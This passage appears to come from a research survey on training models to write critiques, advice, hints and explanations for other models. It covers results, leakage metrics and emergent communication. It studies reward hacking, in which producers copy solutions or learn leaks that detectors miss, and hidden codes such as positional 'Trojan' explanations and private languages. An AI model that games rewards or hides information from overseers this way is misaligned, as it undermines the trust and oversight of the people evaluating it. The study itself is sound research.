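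| Training of the producer | MATH, final accuracy | MATH, correct verdicts | AQuA, final accuracy | AQuA, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No producer | 45.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Examples only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Downstream reward (Retroformer, an earlier method) | 52.3% | 68.0% | 63.4% | 70.6% |
| Downstream reward (the method of Xie and colleagues) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
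| Two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

Downstream rewards raised verdict accuracy on MATH by less than 4 points over training on examples, while the two-stage method raised it by almost 18. Final accuracy improved less, because a correct verdict contains no instructions for repairing the solution. The consumer gets only one attempt in the row without a producer, so some of the 12.7-point gain on MATH may come from being able to revise. Comparing producers with each other avoids this problem.

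A further test suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from verdicts. With 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, a producer trained only in the first stage, which uses no downstream reward, raised final accuracy to 45.9 percent. The method of Xie and colleagues, which relies on the downstream reward, reached 46.1 percent. Both stages together reached 48.6 percent.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, based the reward on preference instead of correctness, which also works for tasks without a single right answer. Their method, RCO, collects four criticisms of each answer and five revisions based on each criticism. A judge model compares every revision with the original answer twice, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards one position. Each criticism's reward is the share of comparisons that its revisions win, with a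 tie counting as half.

They also trained a producer on the same judge's opinion of the criticisms themselves. The table shows how producers with 8 billion parameters affected a group of five consumers.

| What the consumers read before revising | GSM8K, grade-school maths | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No revision (first answers) | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| No criticism | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Criticism from the untrained producer | 58.1% | 25.4% |
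| Criticism from a producer trained to write criticisms the judge prefers | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Criticism from the RCO producer | 71.0% | 32.3% |

Revision without any criticism accounts for over 12 points of the gain on GSM8K. Training with RCO adds about 13 points over the untrained producer. Training the producer on the judge's opinion of its criticisms helped much less, and it lowered accuracy on MATH. People's preferences showed a similar gap between how good criticisms looked and how much they helped. People preferred RCO's criticisms to those of the producer trained on the judge's opinion by 8.5 percentage points, and the resulting revisions by 20.5 points.

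RCO has no separate reward for verdicts, yet it seems to have improved the producer's judgement. On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, the 8-billion-parameter producer's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 77.6 percent. This does not directly contradict Xi and colleagues, since choosing between two responses is a different task from judging whether a single solution is correct. RCO also differs in averaging over several revisions and training on five kinds of task, so it is unclear from the two studies which difference matters.

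### Advising stronger agents

By 2026, researchers were training small models to write messages for models that use tools over many steps. The gains depended heavily on the training method. Agrawal and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The AdviSD method adds corrections to the downstream reward. After an imperfect attempt, another model reads the full record and marks at most five points where different advice might have helped. A copy of the producer receives this feedback and acts as a teacher. The producer being trained does not receive the feedback, but learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

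Some corrections are not useful. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, an agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. Advice to look up the identifier would fix the failure, but more detailed advice about searching would change nothing. They prove, in a simplified model, that unhelpful corrections can limit what the producer eventually learns if they favour good advice less strongly than useful corrections do.

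To filter the corrections, AdviSD estimates whether the original advice affected the consumer's response. It computes the probability the producer assigns to that response with the advice in context and without it. It keeps a correction if the difference is larger than 95 percent of the differences produced by unrelated advice from other tasks. It always keeps corrections at points where the producer gave no advice, since there is no original advice to test.

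The table shows accuracy on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns.

| Source of advice | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| The consumer's own model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 trained on the downstream reward (GRPO) | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 trained with AdviSD, corrections chosen at random | 62.9% | 60.6% |
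| Qwen3 trained with AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The untrained producer lowered both scores by at most about two points. Training on the downstream reward alone produced a gain of about 4 points instead, but advice from a second copy of Claude still helped Claude more. The full method gained 10 points with Gemini and 8 with Claude. These are averages over three training runs and 320 test tasks, so they are more dependable than the tax result. Choosing corrections at random recovered only a small part of AdviSD's advantage over GRPO, which suggests that the filter matters.

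In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the agent requests advice when it is uncertain rather than on a fixed schedule.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* describes a method that does not use reinforcement learning. It first analyses the consumer's failures on training questions and turns them into a list of general strategies and a list of specific instructions. The consumer then tries every strategy on every question, and the method records which worked best. Given the correct answers and these results, a teacher model selects the advice that would have helped. A small producer then learns to predict this advice from the question alone.

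| Task | Consumer | Measure | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | Samaya's commercial agent | grading criteria met | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | perfect purchases | 3.8% | 23.2% |
| Database queries (BIRD) | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | correct results | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Long expert documents | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | checklist items met | 49.7% | 54.5% |

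Advice raised the cost of a financial query from $0.93 to $1.14. The agent's own high-effort mode cost $1.81 and met 56.0 percent of the criteria, 0.6 points less than the agent with advice. The study ran each condition once on 220 questions, so this difference is too small to show that advice is better than extra effort, but advice was clearly cheaper. Samaya, which makes the financial agent, also produced the study.

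### When a message helps

Across these experiments, messages helped when the producer had something the consumer lacked but was able to use. Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain when they trained a Qwen producer to advise GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. They attribute this to GPT-4o mini already knowing anything the producer could have learned. Liu and colleagues also saw no benefit on three of their training datasets, and suspect this was because UnifiedQA had already been trained on them.

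Xi and colleagues started the producer from the same base model as the consumer, and it gained an advantage by practising verdicts. A producer can also learn which mistakes a particular consumer tends to make. In the financial study, the teacher's advice raised the share of essential criteria met on validation questions from 63.0 to 69.3 percent. Removing the specific instructions drawn from the agent's past failures eliminated the whole gain, leaving the share at 62.6 percent.

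A producer helps less when it lacks the same information as the consumer. In the BIRD experiment, the producer saw only the question and a short hint, not the structure of the database, so it had to guess which tables and columns the query should use, and the consumer was already getting those choices wrong. The producer raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 11.3 points when the study gave the consumer the best strategy for each question, chosen with hindsight.

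The shopping experiment shows that a consumer with all the facts may still miss a reasoning step. A typical instruction asks for green trousers in size xx-large for under 50 dollars. The consumer often failed to infer that it had to click the buttons for colour and size. The producer copied these options from the instruction and told the consumer to click them before buying. This added no information in Shannon's sense, but it made the instruction's information usable. Advice containing only the options raised perfect purchases from 3.8 to 19.4 percent, which was most of the total gain. A simple text-matching rule could have extracted the options without a trained producer.

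The consumer must also be able to act on a message. Akyürek and colleagues found that only the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could revise its work in response to criticism. Xi and colleagues enabled much smaller consumers to do this by first training them on 12,000 examples of revision.

The advice has to suit the model that receives it. The small shopping agent benefited from being told the exact name of the button to click, but not from advice to inspect all the option buttons. The financial agent, which runs on a much stronger model, benefited mostly from general instructions, such as to cover every company named in the question. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* suggests that a stronger model can decide for itself when general advice applies. The results fit this explanation, but the two agents also had different tasks and tools, and the study did not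 test both kinds of advice on a weak and a strong model doing the same task.

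## Does the message give the answer away?

The most direct way to give away the answer to the shirt problem is to write "The answer is 50." The producer can also state the decisive step, "Divide 40 by 0.8", which leaves the consumer only the arithmetic. A third way is to encode the answer in what the message mentions or leaves out. If the question has two options and the producer mentions the shop only when the first option is right, a consumer that has learned this pattern can choose correctly even though the message never refers to either option.

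A message leaks the label if the consumer can recover the label without doing the reasoning that the message should support. A stated answer is easy to recognise, but how much a decisive step gives away is a matter of degree, because every useful hint leaves the consumer less to work out. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side", which suggests a strategy, with a hint that x² − 5x + 6 equals (x − 2)(x − 3), which does the factoring.

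### When handing over the answer spoils the result

Stating the answer is sometimes fine. If a producer correctly works out a tax refund from information it will also have when deployed, the user has what they wanted.

The training result is misleading if the producer sees the label only in training. In use, the producer has no label to copy and has not been trained to work out the answer itself.

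Leakage is also a problem when the consumer is supposed to learn from the messages. In the work of Cetin and colleagues and of Xia and colleagues, the messages are teaching material, and the consumer later has to answer new questions without them, so even a list of correct answers would not prepare it well.

Zhou and colleagues have another reason to discourage giving the answer away. Their producer is never given the label, so any answer in its message is its own. But it has only 4 billion parameters and rewrites questions for consumers with up to 72 billion. If a strong consumer relied on a weak producer's answers, it would repeat the producer's mistakes.

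### Separating help from leakage

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure, LAS, that tries to correct for leakage. In the paper's setup, one model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model, the simulator, tries to predict that answer, whether or not it is correct. The same calculation works for a producer's messages if the label replaces the first model's answer.

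The simulator makes three predictions for each message: from the question alone, from the message alone, and from both together. The effect of the message is +1 if the simulator is right with both but wrong with the question alone, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The message counts as leaking if the simulator is right from the message alone. LAS averages the effect separately in the two groups and then takes the midpoint:

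LAS = ½ (average effect of leaking messages + average effect of other messages)

A human explanation can have an effect of −1. One question in the data asks when people buy more products, and the options include "economic boom" and "being able to use". The person's explanation for "economic boom" was only "being able to use". The simulator answered correctly without this explanation but incorrectly with it.

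Suppose 90 percent of a producer's messages leak the answer and have an average effect of +0.40, while the other 10 percent have an average effect of −0.05. The plain average is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.05), or +0.355. LAS gives leaking messages half the weight, however little they explain, so it is ½ (0.40 − 0.05), or +0.175. That is about half the plain average, but still clearly positive, even though the producer's messages do slight harm when they don't leak.

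Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that about 85 percent of human explanations leak in one set of commonsense questions, and about 97 percent in a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their score, LAS, weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally so that the larger one does not dominate. At 97 percent, however, each explanation in the small group counts about 32 times as much as one in the large group, so a few odd cases can move the score a lot. LAS also misclassifies some explanations as leaking, because on a question with two options the simulator will guess right half the time from an explanation that contains no information.

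Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that LAS is undefined if every message leaks, because one of the two groups is then empty. LAS was also one of the measures that gave high scores to mere restatements in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues' own measure, REV, uses such a restatement as its baseline, b. They train one model, g′, to predict the label from b, and another, g, to predict it from b together with the explanation r. The score for label y is

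REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.7 and g gives it 0.9, the explanation adds about 0.36 bits. An explanation that only repeats the baseline adds nothing, and one that points to a different answer gets a negative score. REV can be positive for a wrong answer if the explanation supporting it is informative, so Chen and colleagues recommend using it alongside accuracy.

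Jiang and colleagues object that the baseline already contains the answer. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation can add only about 0.015 bits. Their measure, RORA, removes the leak from the explanation instead, in three stages:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues expect such a model to rely on shortcuts because it cannot follow the reasoning, so the words that influence it most are probably the leaking ones.
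2. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible label. "The answer is True" also becomes "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same.
3. An evaluator learns to predict the label from the question and all versions of the explanation, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what works equally well in every version.

The score is the log-probability this evaluator gives the label minus the log-probability given by a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The measures have different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

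| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question restated with its answer | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA scores both sets of facts higher than both empty explanations, and adding the answer after the facts barely changes its score. REV scores the restatement near zero, as intended, but scores the bare answer highest. g′ probably could not always predict the label from the restated sentence, so an explicit "The answer is True" still added information.

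RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did. This is weaker evidence for the correction, because ranking by accuracy gain without adjusting for leakage gave the same order. RORA's first stage can remove only leaks that a simple model detects, so a leak that takes some reasoning to decode, such as "the answer equals 2³ − 1", might pass as an explanation.

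### Answers hidden in a selection

Explanations that consist only of highlighted words from the text can leak the answer without containing it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a method that highlights the first word if the model's output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. The words may be "the" and "film", but their positions reveal the output exactly. Pruthi and colleagues note that several existing methods can produce such explanations, which other researchers call Trojan explanations.

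A condition on probabilities makes the idea precise. Let x be the text, S(x) the set of positions that the selector highlights, and x_s the words at a particular set of positions s. The selection encodes the label y if, for some s and some words w,

P(y | x_s = w, S(x) = s) ≠ P(y | x_s = w)

On the right, a reader knows only that the words w occur at those positions, while on the left the reader also knows that the selector chose them. If the two probabilities differ, the choice adds information about the label beyond what the words provide.

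In the two-word scheme, suppose that half of all film reviews are positive, that an output of 1 means positive, and that "film" is the second word equally often in positive and negative reviews. Seeing that the second word is "film" then leaves the probability of a positive review at 0.5, but knowing that the selector highlighted that word raises it to 1.

Sensible selections often meet the condition too, to a lesser degree. Suppose 90 percent of reviews with "dull" at some position are negative. If a selector picks "dull" as the most telling word, the probability that the review is negative might rise to 95 percent, because a positive review containing "dull" would probably also contain a stronger word of praise, which the selector would have picked instead. So the size of the difference matters, and a strict ban on encoding would rule out many sensible selections.

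The same can happen when a producer chooses which passages of a hidden story to quote, as in the debate experiments of Arnesen and colleagues. A consumer in training can learn a code, but a fixed consumer can benefit from one only if it already happens to respond to the pattern.

The form of a sentence can also reveal a label. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) studied explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. An explanation of the form "A is a B" usually accompanies the label "entailment" (it follows), and "A is not a B" usually accompanies "contradiction". A model can learn this association without considering what A and B are.

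Their test therefore never shows the explanation to the model. If the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the test changes the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl" to "The animal is barking at the girl" and checks whether the model's verdict matches what the explanation implies. This avoids the leak but works only for explanations that translate into simple logical relations, and Jiang and colleagues consider most free-text explanations too complex for that.

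### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the student explanations only during training, so it has none when it is tested. They compare explaining a model's decisions to explaining past admissions decisions to a future applicant. The applicant studies earlier cases, some with the committee's reasons, and then has to predict decisions on new cases without reasons.

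In this protocol, two copies of a student model learn to predict a teacher's outputs from the same examples. One copy also receives explanations during training, but neither receives any during the test. The value of the explanations is how much more often that copy agrees with the teacher on new examples. A stated answer or a positional code has no value here, because the student already has the teacher's outputs in training and gets no explanations to decode in the test.

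A student trained on 600 film reviews matched the labels 81.5 percent of the time when human experts had highlighted words in the reviews, and 75.5 percent without highlights. Training on 1,200 reviews without highlights gave 81.1 percent, so the highlights helped about as much as 600 more reviews. The student reached 81.5 percent when it was trained to direct its attention to the highlighted words, but 75.2 percent when it was trained to reproduce the highlights as a second task. A low score can therefore mean that the student had no good way to learn from an explanation.

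In principle, the teacher could still send the student all its weights as an "explanation", which would let the student predict the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted passages, and by using students with a different architecture from the teacher's.

The protocol suits teaching better than advice. An adviser that tells a consumer which database table to query may help a great deal with that question but teach it nothing for the next one. If the consumer were tested without the message, this advice would look useless.

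### Rewarding steps the student could have taken

Copying is the obvious shortcut for Cetin and colleagues' producer, which sees the full solution. Their reward has two terms:

r = r_SS − λ · r_KL

The first term, r_SS, is high when the student gives the solution a high probability after reading the question and the explanation. On its own, this term rewards explanations that copy the solution. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so if the explanation contains it word for word, the student will give the solution a high probability.

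The second term, r_KL, compares the producer's probabilities for each token of the explanation with the student's. The producer sees the solution, while the student sees only the question and the explanation so far. The term is large where the producer, knowing the solution, writes something the student would not have expected. If the producer is almost certain of a token, the divergence is about 0.7 when the student gives that token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 when the student gives it 0.001. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3.

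The penalty still allows an explanation to end with "so the original price was 50" if the earlier steps have made 50 the likely next word for the student. It falls mainly on answers that the earlier steps did not make likely, so it discourages unexplained leaps as well as copied solutions.

Both terms combine an average over tokens with 0.01 times the value at the worst token, because an average alone barely penalizes a single unexplained leap. In a 1,000-token explanation, a leap with a divergence of 6.9 at one token adds only 0.007 to the average, and the producer could halve that by padding the explanation to 2,000 tokens. The worst-token part adds 0.069 regardless of length.

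Cetin and colleagues tested the reward by removing each part. A 7-billion-parameter producer wrote explanations for about 17,000 maths and coding problems. A student of the same size trained on these explanations and then answered new questions without any messages, which is the main feature of Pruthi and colleagues' protocol. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

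| What the student trained on | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| Explanations, full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Explanations, no worst-token parts | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Explanations, no r_KL | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |

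Without r_KL, the producer learned to repeat the solution. Its messages earned a high downstream reward, but its students ended up worse than they started. Without the worst-token parts, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's, and many steps repeated one another in different words, but the students lost only 2 points.

The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is less certain than the collapse without r_KL. AIME has only 30 questions, and the difference there is a single question. A larger student, with 32 billion parameters, showed a smaller lead, averaging 73.2 percent against 71.5.

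A separate experiment tested whether the reward measures teaching value in general. Before any reinforcement learning, the producer wrote 16 explanations for each problem. Cetin and colleagues sorted them into 16 sets by reward and trained one student on each set. Students trained on higher-ranked sets tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.89 between rank and accuracy.

### Penalising a jump in the answer's probability

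Zhou and colleagues use a cheaper test that needs no teaching. A judge model computes how predictable the correct answer is from the original question, x, and from the producer's rewritten question, x′. Their scale is *perplexity*, which for an answer y of L tokens is

PPL(y | q) = P(y | q)^(−1/L)

A perplexity of 1 means the judge gave the answer a probability of 1, and higher values mean it gave the answer a lower probability. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus 1 if PPL(y | x) is more than 5 times PPL(y | x′).

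Suppose the answer is one token long and its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.5. Its perplexity falls from 50 to 2, a ratio of 25, so the penalty cancels the reward. If the answer has two tokens and the same overall probabilities, its perplexity falls from about 7.1 to 1.4. The ratio is exactly 5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the producer keeps its reward. With three tokens, the ratio is only 2.9. The probability of a long answer can therefore rise much more before the penalty applies.

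It can also penalize good help, because perplexity alone cannot distinguish a question that has become easier from one that contains its answer. Rewriting the shirt question as "40 dollars is 80 percent of what price?" doesn't give the answer away, but it should make the answer, 50, more likely. If the judge's probability for 50 rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the ratio would be 6 and the penalty would apply.

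Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold by inserting leaks into some rewritten maths questions and checking how well each value detected them. A threshold of 5 caught 87 percent of the leaks. At 10, the test missed half of them, and at 1.5, about 17 percent of the rewrites it flagged contained no leak. The test also detects paraphrases that a search for the answer would miss. For a question whose answer is 7, "The answer equals 2³ − 1" gave a ratio of 17.5. Rewording "What is 1+1?" gave a ratio of only 1.17, because the answer was predictable from the start. But inserted leaks may be easier to detect than those a producer would learn to write in training, and penalising visible leaks creates an incentive for less visible ones.

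The penalty applies only when the producer gives away the correct answer. If the producer gives away a wrong answer and the consumer copies it, the producer earns 0 because the final answer is wrong. If the consumer copies a correct answer, the producer earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 1, so giving away an answer generally earns no reward if the detector works.

The table shows the effect of leaving the penalty out. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school maths problems.

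| Consumer | Test | Original questions | Rewritten, no penalty | Rewritten, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 49.1% | 53.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | GSM-Plus | 45.3% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 46.1% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | GSM-Plus | 67.2% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 76.7% | 81.2% | 83.0% |
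| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | GSM-Plus | 81.8% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

The penalty adds between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The smallest gain is only about three questions on MATH-500, but the penalty helped in all six comparisons. Without it, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly during training and later declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the producer exploiting leaks. A producer trained without the penalty still led to much higher accuracy than the original questions did, so leakage had not replaced most of the useful rewriting.

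### Hints whose benefit outlasts them

Xia and colleagues write hints only for training questions that the consumer has failed on every attempt. A hint that contains the answer or a key calculation gets a fixed reward of −0.2, and the consumer never sees it. A valid hint's reward is the product of two factors. The first is the chance that a group of attempts with the hint will include both right and wrong answers, which the consumer needs in order to learn. The second estimates whether success with the hint would carry over to the question without it.

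This estimate uses the consumer's own probabilities. For each correct attempt τ on question q with hint h, the *hint reliance* is

ρ = log P(τ | q, h) − log P(τ | q)

It is near zero if the consumer could almost as easily have written the same solution without the hint. Let ρ_c be the average over correct attempts, p_h the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it. Xia and colleagues prove that

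ρ_c = log(p_h / p) + D

where D is the KL divergence between the correct solutions that the consumer writes with the hint and those it writes without it. Since D cannot be negative, it follows that p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ_c). If half the attempts succeed with a hint and the reliance is 0.7, the success rate without the hint must be at least about 25 percent. With a reliance of 4.6, the guarantee falls to 0.5 percent.

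The identity also shows that a hint can't raise the success rate without some reliance. A hint that raises success from 1 percent to 50 percent has a reliance of at least log 50, or 3.9, even if the consumer's correct solutions look exactly as they would have without it. So a hint that makes an impossible question solvable will always look somewhat like a shortcut on this measure.

In training, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the length of the solution so that long solutions aren't at a disadvantage, and the second factor becomes exp(−ρ/0.3). The guarantee no longer applies to this version, so the evidence for the reward has to come from the experiments. A reliance of 0.01 per token reduces the reward by only about 3 percent, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10, where the bound guarantees practically nothing.

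Those experiments compared ordinary GRPO, training with hints rewarded only for producing mixed results, and training with hints that earned the full reward. The consumers received no hints during testing.

| Consumer | Tests | GRPO, no hints | Hints, mixed results only | Hints, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | maths | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | other subjects | 33.1% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
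| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | maths | 41.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | other subjects | 47.4% | 49.2% | 51.0% |

Without the second factor, hints account for roughly half to two thirds of the improvement. That factor adds another 0.8 to 1.8 points, but it takes a lot of computation. With the smaller consumer, each training step took about 3.8 times as long as in ordinary GRPO.

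Training with the full reward also produced shorter hints with fewer formulas. For a geometry problem about the path of an intersection point, the hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. The producer trained without the second factor wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and named the equations to solve. The consumer succeeded on one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one. The first factor alone is 0.98 for the long hint and 0.66 for the short one, so the short hint gets the higher full reward only if its reliance is lower by at least 0.12 per token.

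The filter for leaked answers isn't reliable. Another problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25. One hint from the full method described the result as "just above 25". The filter accepted this hint, though it nearly gives the answer and is slightly wrong. The hint didn't help much either, as only one attempt in eight succeeded.

### A tutor that may not hand over the solution

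In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the producer is a maths tutor that talks with a fixed student model for up to 22 turns. The tutor doesn't see the solution. An earlier tutor, TutorRL, earned its reward when the student solved the same problem with the conversation still in view, so the easiest way to succeed was to tell the student the answer. Its developers had to balance the reward against a penalty for giving the answer away.

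Macina and colleagues change the test. The student gets a different problem with the same structure but new numbers or a new story, and the test hides everything the tutor wrote. Only the student's own turns remain. If p₀ is the student's success rate on the new problem before the conversation and p₁ is the rate afterwards, an improvement counts as

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A student that goes from 25 to 55 percent has made 40 percent of the possible improvement. The answer to the first problem is now of no direct use, but when training used only this reward, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations. The simulated student improved just as much.

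The tutor no longer needed to tell the student the answer, but it still wasn't penalized for doing so. Telling may also have helped legitimately. A full solution to one problem shows the student the method for the next, and the student can repeat the steps in its own turns, where they remain even when the tutor's words are hidden.

Macina and colleagues therefore add two conditions, which another language model checks. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not give the solution or leave only a trivial step. If it breaks either condition, it is penalized regardless of how much the student improved. Because the student's improvement no longer depends on being told the answer, there is no trade-off to tune, and the same settings worked for tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

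The simulated student learned equally well either way, so the case for this ban rests on research about people, who tend to remember more of what they produce themselves than of what they read. The evaluations did not measure human learning directly. A separate model that rates teaching rated the 4-billion-parameter tutor's replies above those of human teachers 78 percent of the time, up from 30 percent before training. The trained tutors also asked students to justify their steps more than twice as often, though the reward did not measure this. But they stopped assigning independent work, because its benefits come only after the conversation has ended and so did not count toward the reward.

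## Do speaker and listener drift into a private language?

In the shirt example, "Read the question slowly" could mean that the first option is right, if the consumer had learned to interpret it that way. Researchers in *emergent communication* study how such codes arise. They reward two models, usually called the speaker and the listener (here, the producer and the consumer), only for success at a shared task, and then examine the signals that develop.

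### A game with many perfect codes

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic setup in 1969. A producer observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a consumer acts on it, and both gain if the action fits the state. Most experiments use a version called the *referential game*. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) gives an example in which the producer sees a picture of a pencil, the target, and writes a message. The consumer sees the target mixed in with other pictures, called distractors, and has to use the message to pick it out.

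Suppose there are three pictures, of a dog, a cat and a tree. Each is the target equally often, and the other two are the distractors. The producer can send one of three words.

| | English | Swapped code | Ambiguous code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the dog | dog | tree | dog |
| Word for the cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Word for the tree | tree | cat | tree |
| Success if the consumer knows the code | 100% | 100% | 67% |
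| Success if the consumer reads English | 100% | 0% | 67% |

If the consumer can learn the code, success depends only on whether each picture has its own word. Three pictures and three words allow 6 such codes, and ten pictures and ten words allow more than 3.6 million. All of them earn the full reward, so training does not favour English. If the consumer is fixed and reads English, a word used for the wrong picture earns no reward. This prevents a private language only to the extent that the consumer reads messages the way people do.

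### Signals that also work on noise

The signals need not describe anything a person would notice. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated an earlier experiment in which two small neural networks saw the same two photographs, always of different kinds of thing. The producer knew which one was the target and sent one of 100 symbols to help the other network pick it. The networks learned to play well in 96 of 100 training runs. Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random numbers, and the best pair still succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

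For over 99 percent of the noise pairs, the producer changed its symbol when the target changed. The symbols therefore seem to have encoded how the target differed from the other input in some low-level property, rather than what either input showed.

Measurements inside the networks support this. Bouchacourt and Baroni computed how similar each network's representations were for every pair of images, then compared these similarities between the networks and with those in the original image data. The correlation between the two networks was 0.98, but the correlation with the original data was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original data but −0.27 in the producer. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

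In a second game, the networks saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so they could not rely on the details of one picture. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The best pair scored 83 percent, so its symbols must have captured something that different photographs of the same thing share, but it also scored 87 percent on noise.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same pattern with a modern vision model. They added a penalty that kept both networks' representations close to the original image data. This stopped the representations from drifting, but the networks still communicated about noise at better than chance and got no better at telling apart pairs such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree.

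### Ambiguity and misunderstanding

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, explain part of what goes wrong by dividing the game's loss in two. In their main version, the consumer has to reconstruct the object X from the message M, and the loss is the average of −log ρ(X | M), where ρ is the probability the consumer gives the right object. They prove that

loss = H(X | M) + E[ KL( ρ* ‖ ρ ) ]

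The first term, the *information loss*, is the uncertainty left for an ideal reader who knows exactly how the producer uses its messages. It is zero if every message refers to a single object. In the second term, the *co-adaptation loss*, ρ* stands for that reader's probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far the actual consumer's probabilities are from them.

For instance, a producer might have to name four equally likely objects. If it uses a different word for each, but the consumer gives the right object a probability of only 0.5, the information loss is zero and the co-adaptation loss is 1 bit. If it instead uses one word for two objects and another word for the other two, and the consumer understands this perfectly, the information loss is 1 bit and the co-adaptation loss is zero. The total loss is the same, but it comes from misunderstanding in the first case and from an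 ambiguous language in the second.

Rita and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes. The information loss fell to almost zero even for new objects, so the messages were unambiguous. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker and listener had learned a shared code for the training objects that did not extend to others.

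To prevent this overfitting, Rita and colleagues replaced the consumer after every update to the producer and trained each new one only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. They tested the producer's language by teaching it to another consumer, which had to reconstruct new objects. Their method raised this consumer's score from 0.58 to 0.95. The producer also became more likely to give similar objects similar messages. With photographs, the benefit was smaller when training data was plentiful, but the score rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when the networks trained on only 1 percent of a set of face photographs.

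Co-adaptation isn't harmful in itself. When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation term from the producer's objective, the score on new objects was 15 points lower. Having to be understood by a partner seems to encourage a more regular language, as long as the partner doesn't just memorise the examples.

### Starting from English

These networks began with meaningless symbols, whereas the producers in the earlier sections already knew English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether that prevents *language drift*, a change during training in what a producer's words mean or how it uses them, away from ordinary language. Their producer learned to write captions for cartoon scenes with two characters, Mike and Jenny. It then played a referential game with one target and one distractor. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish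 three kinds of drift:

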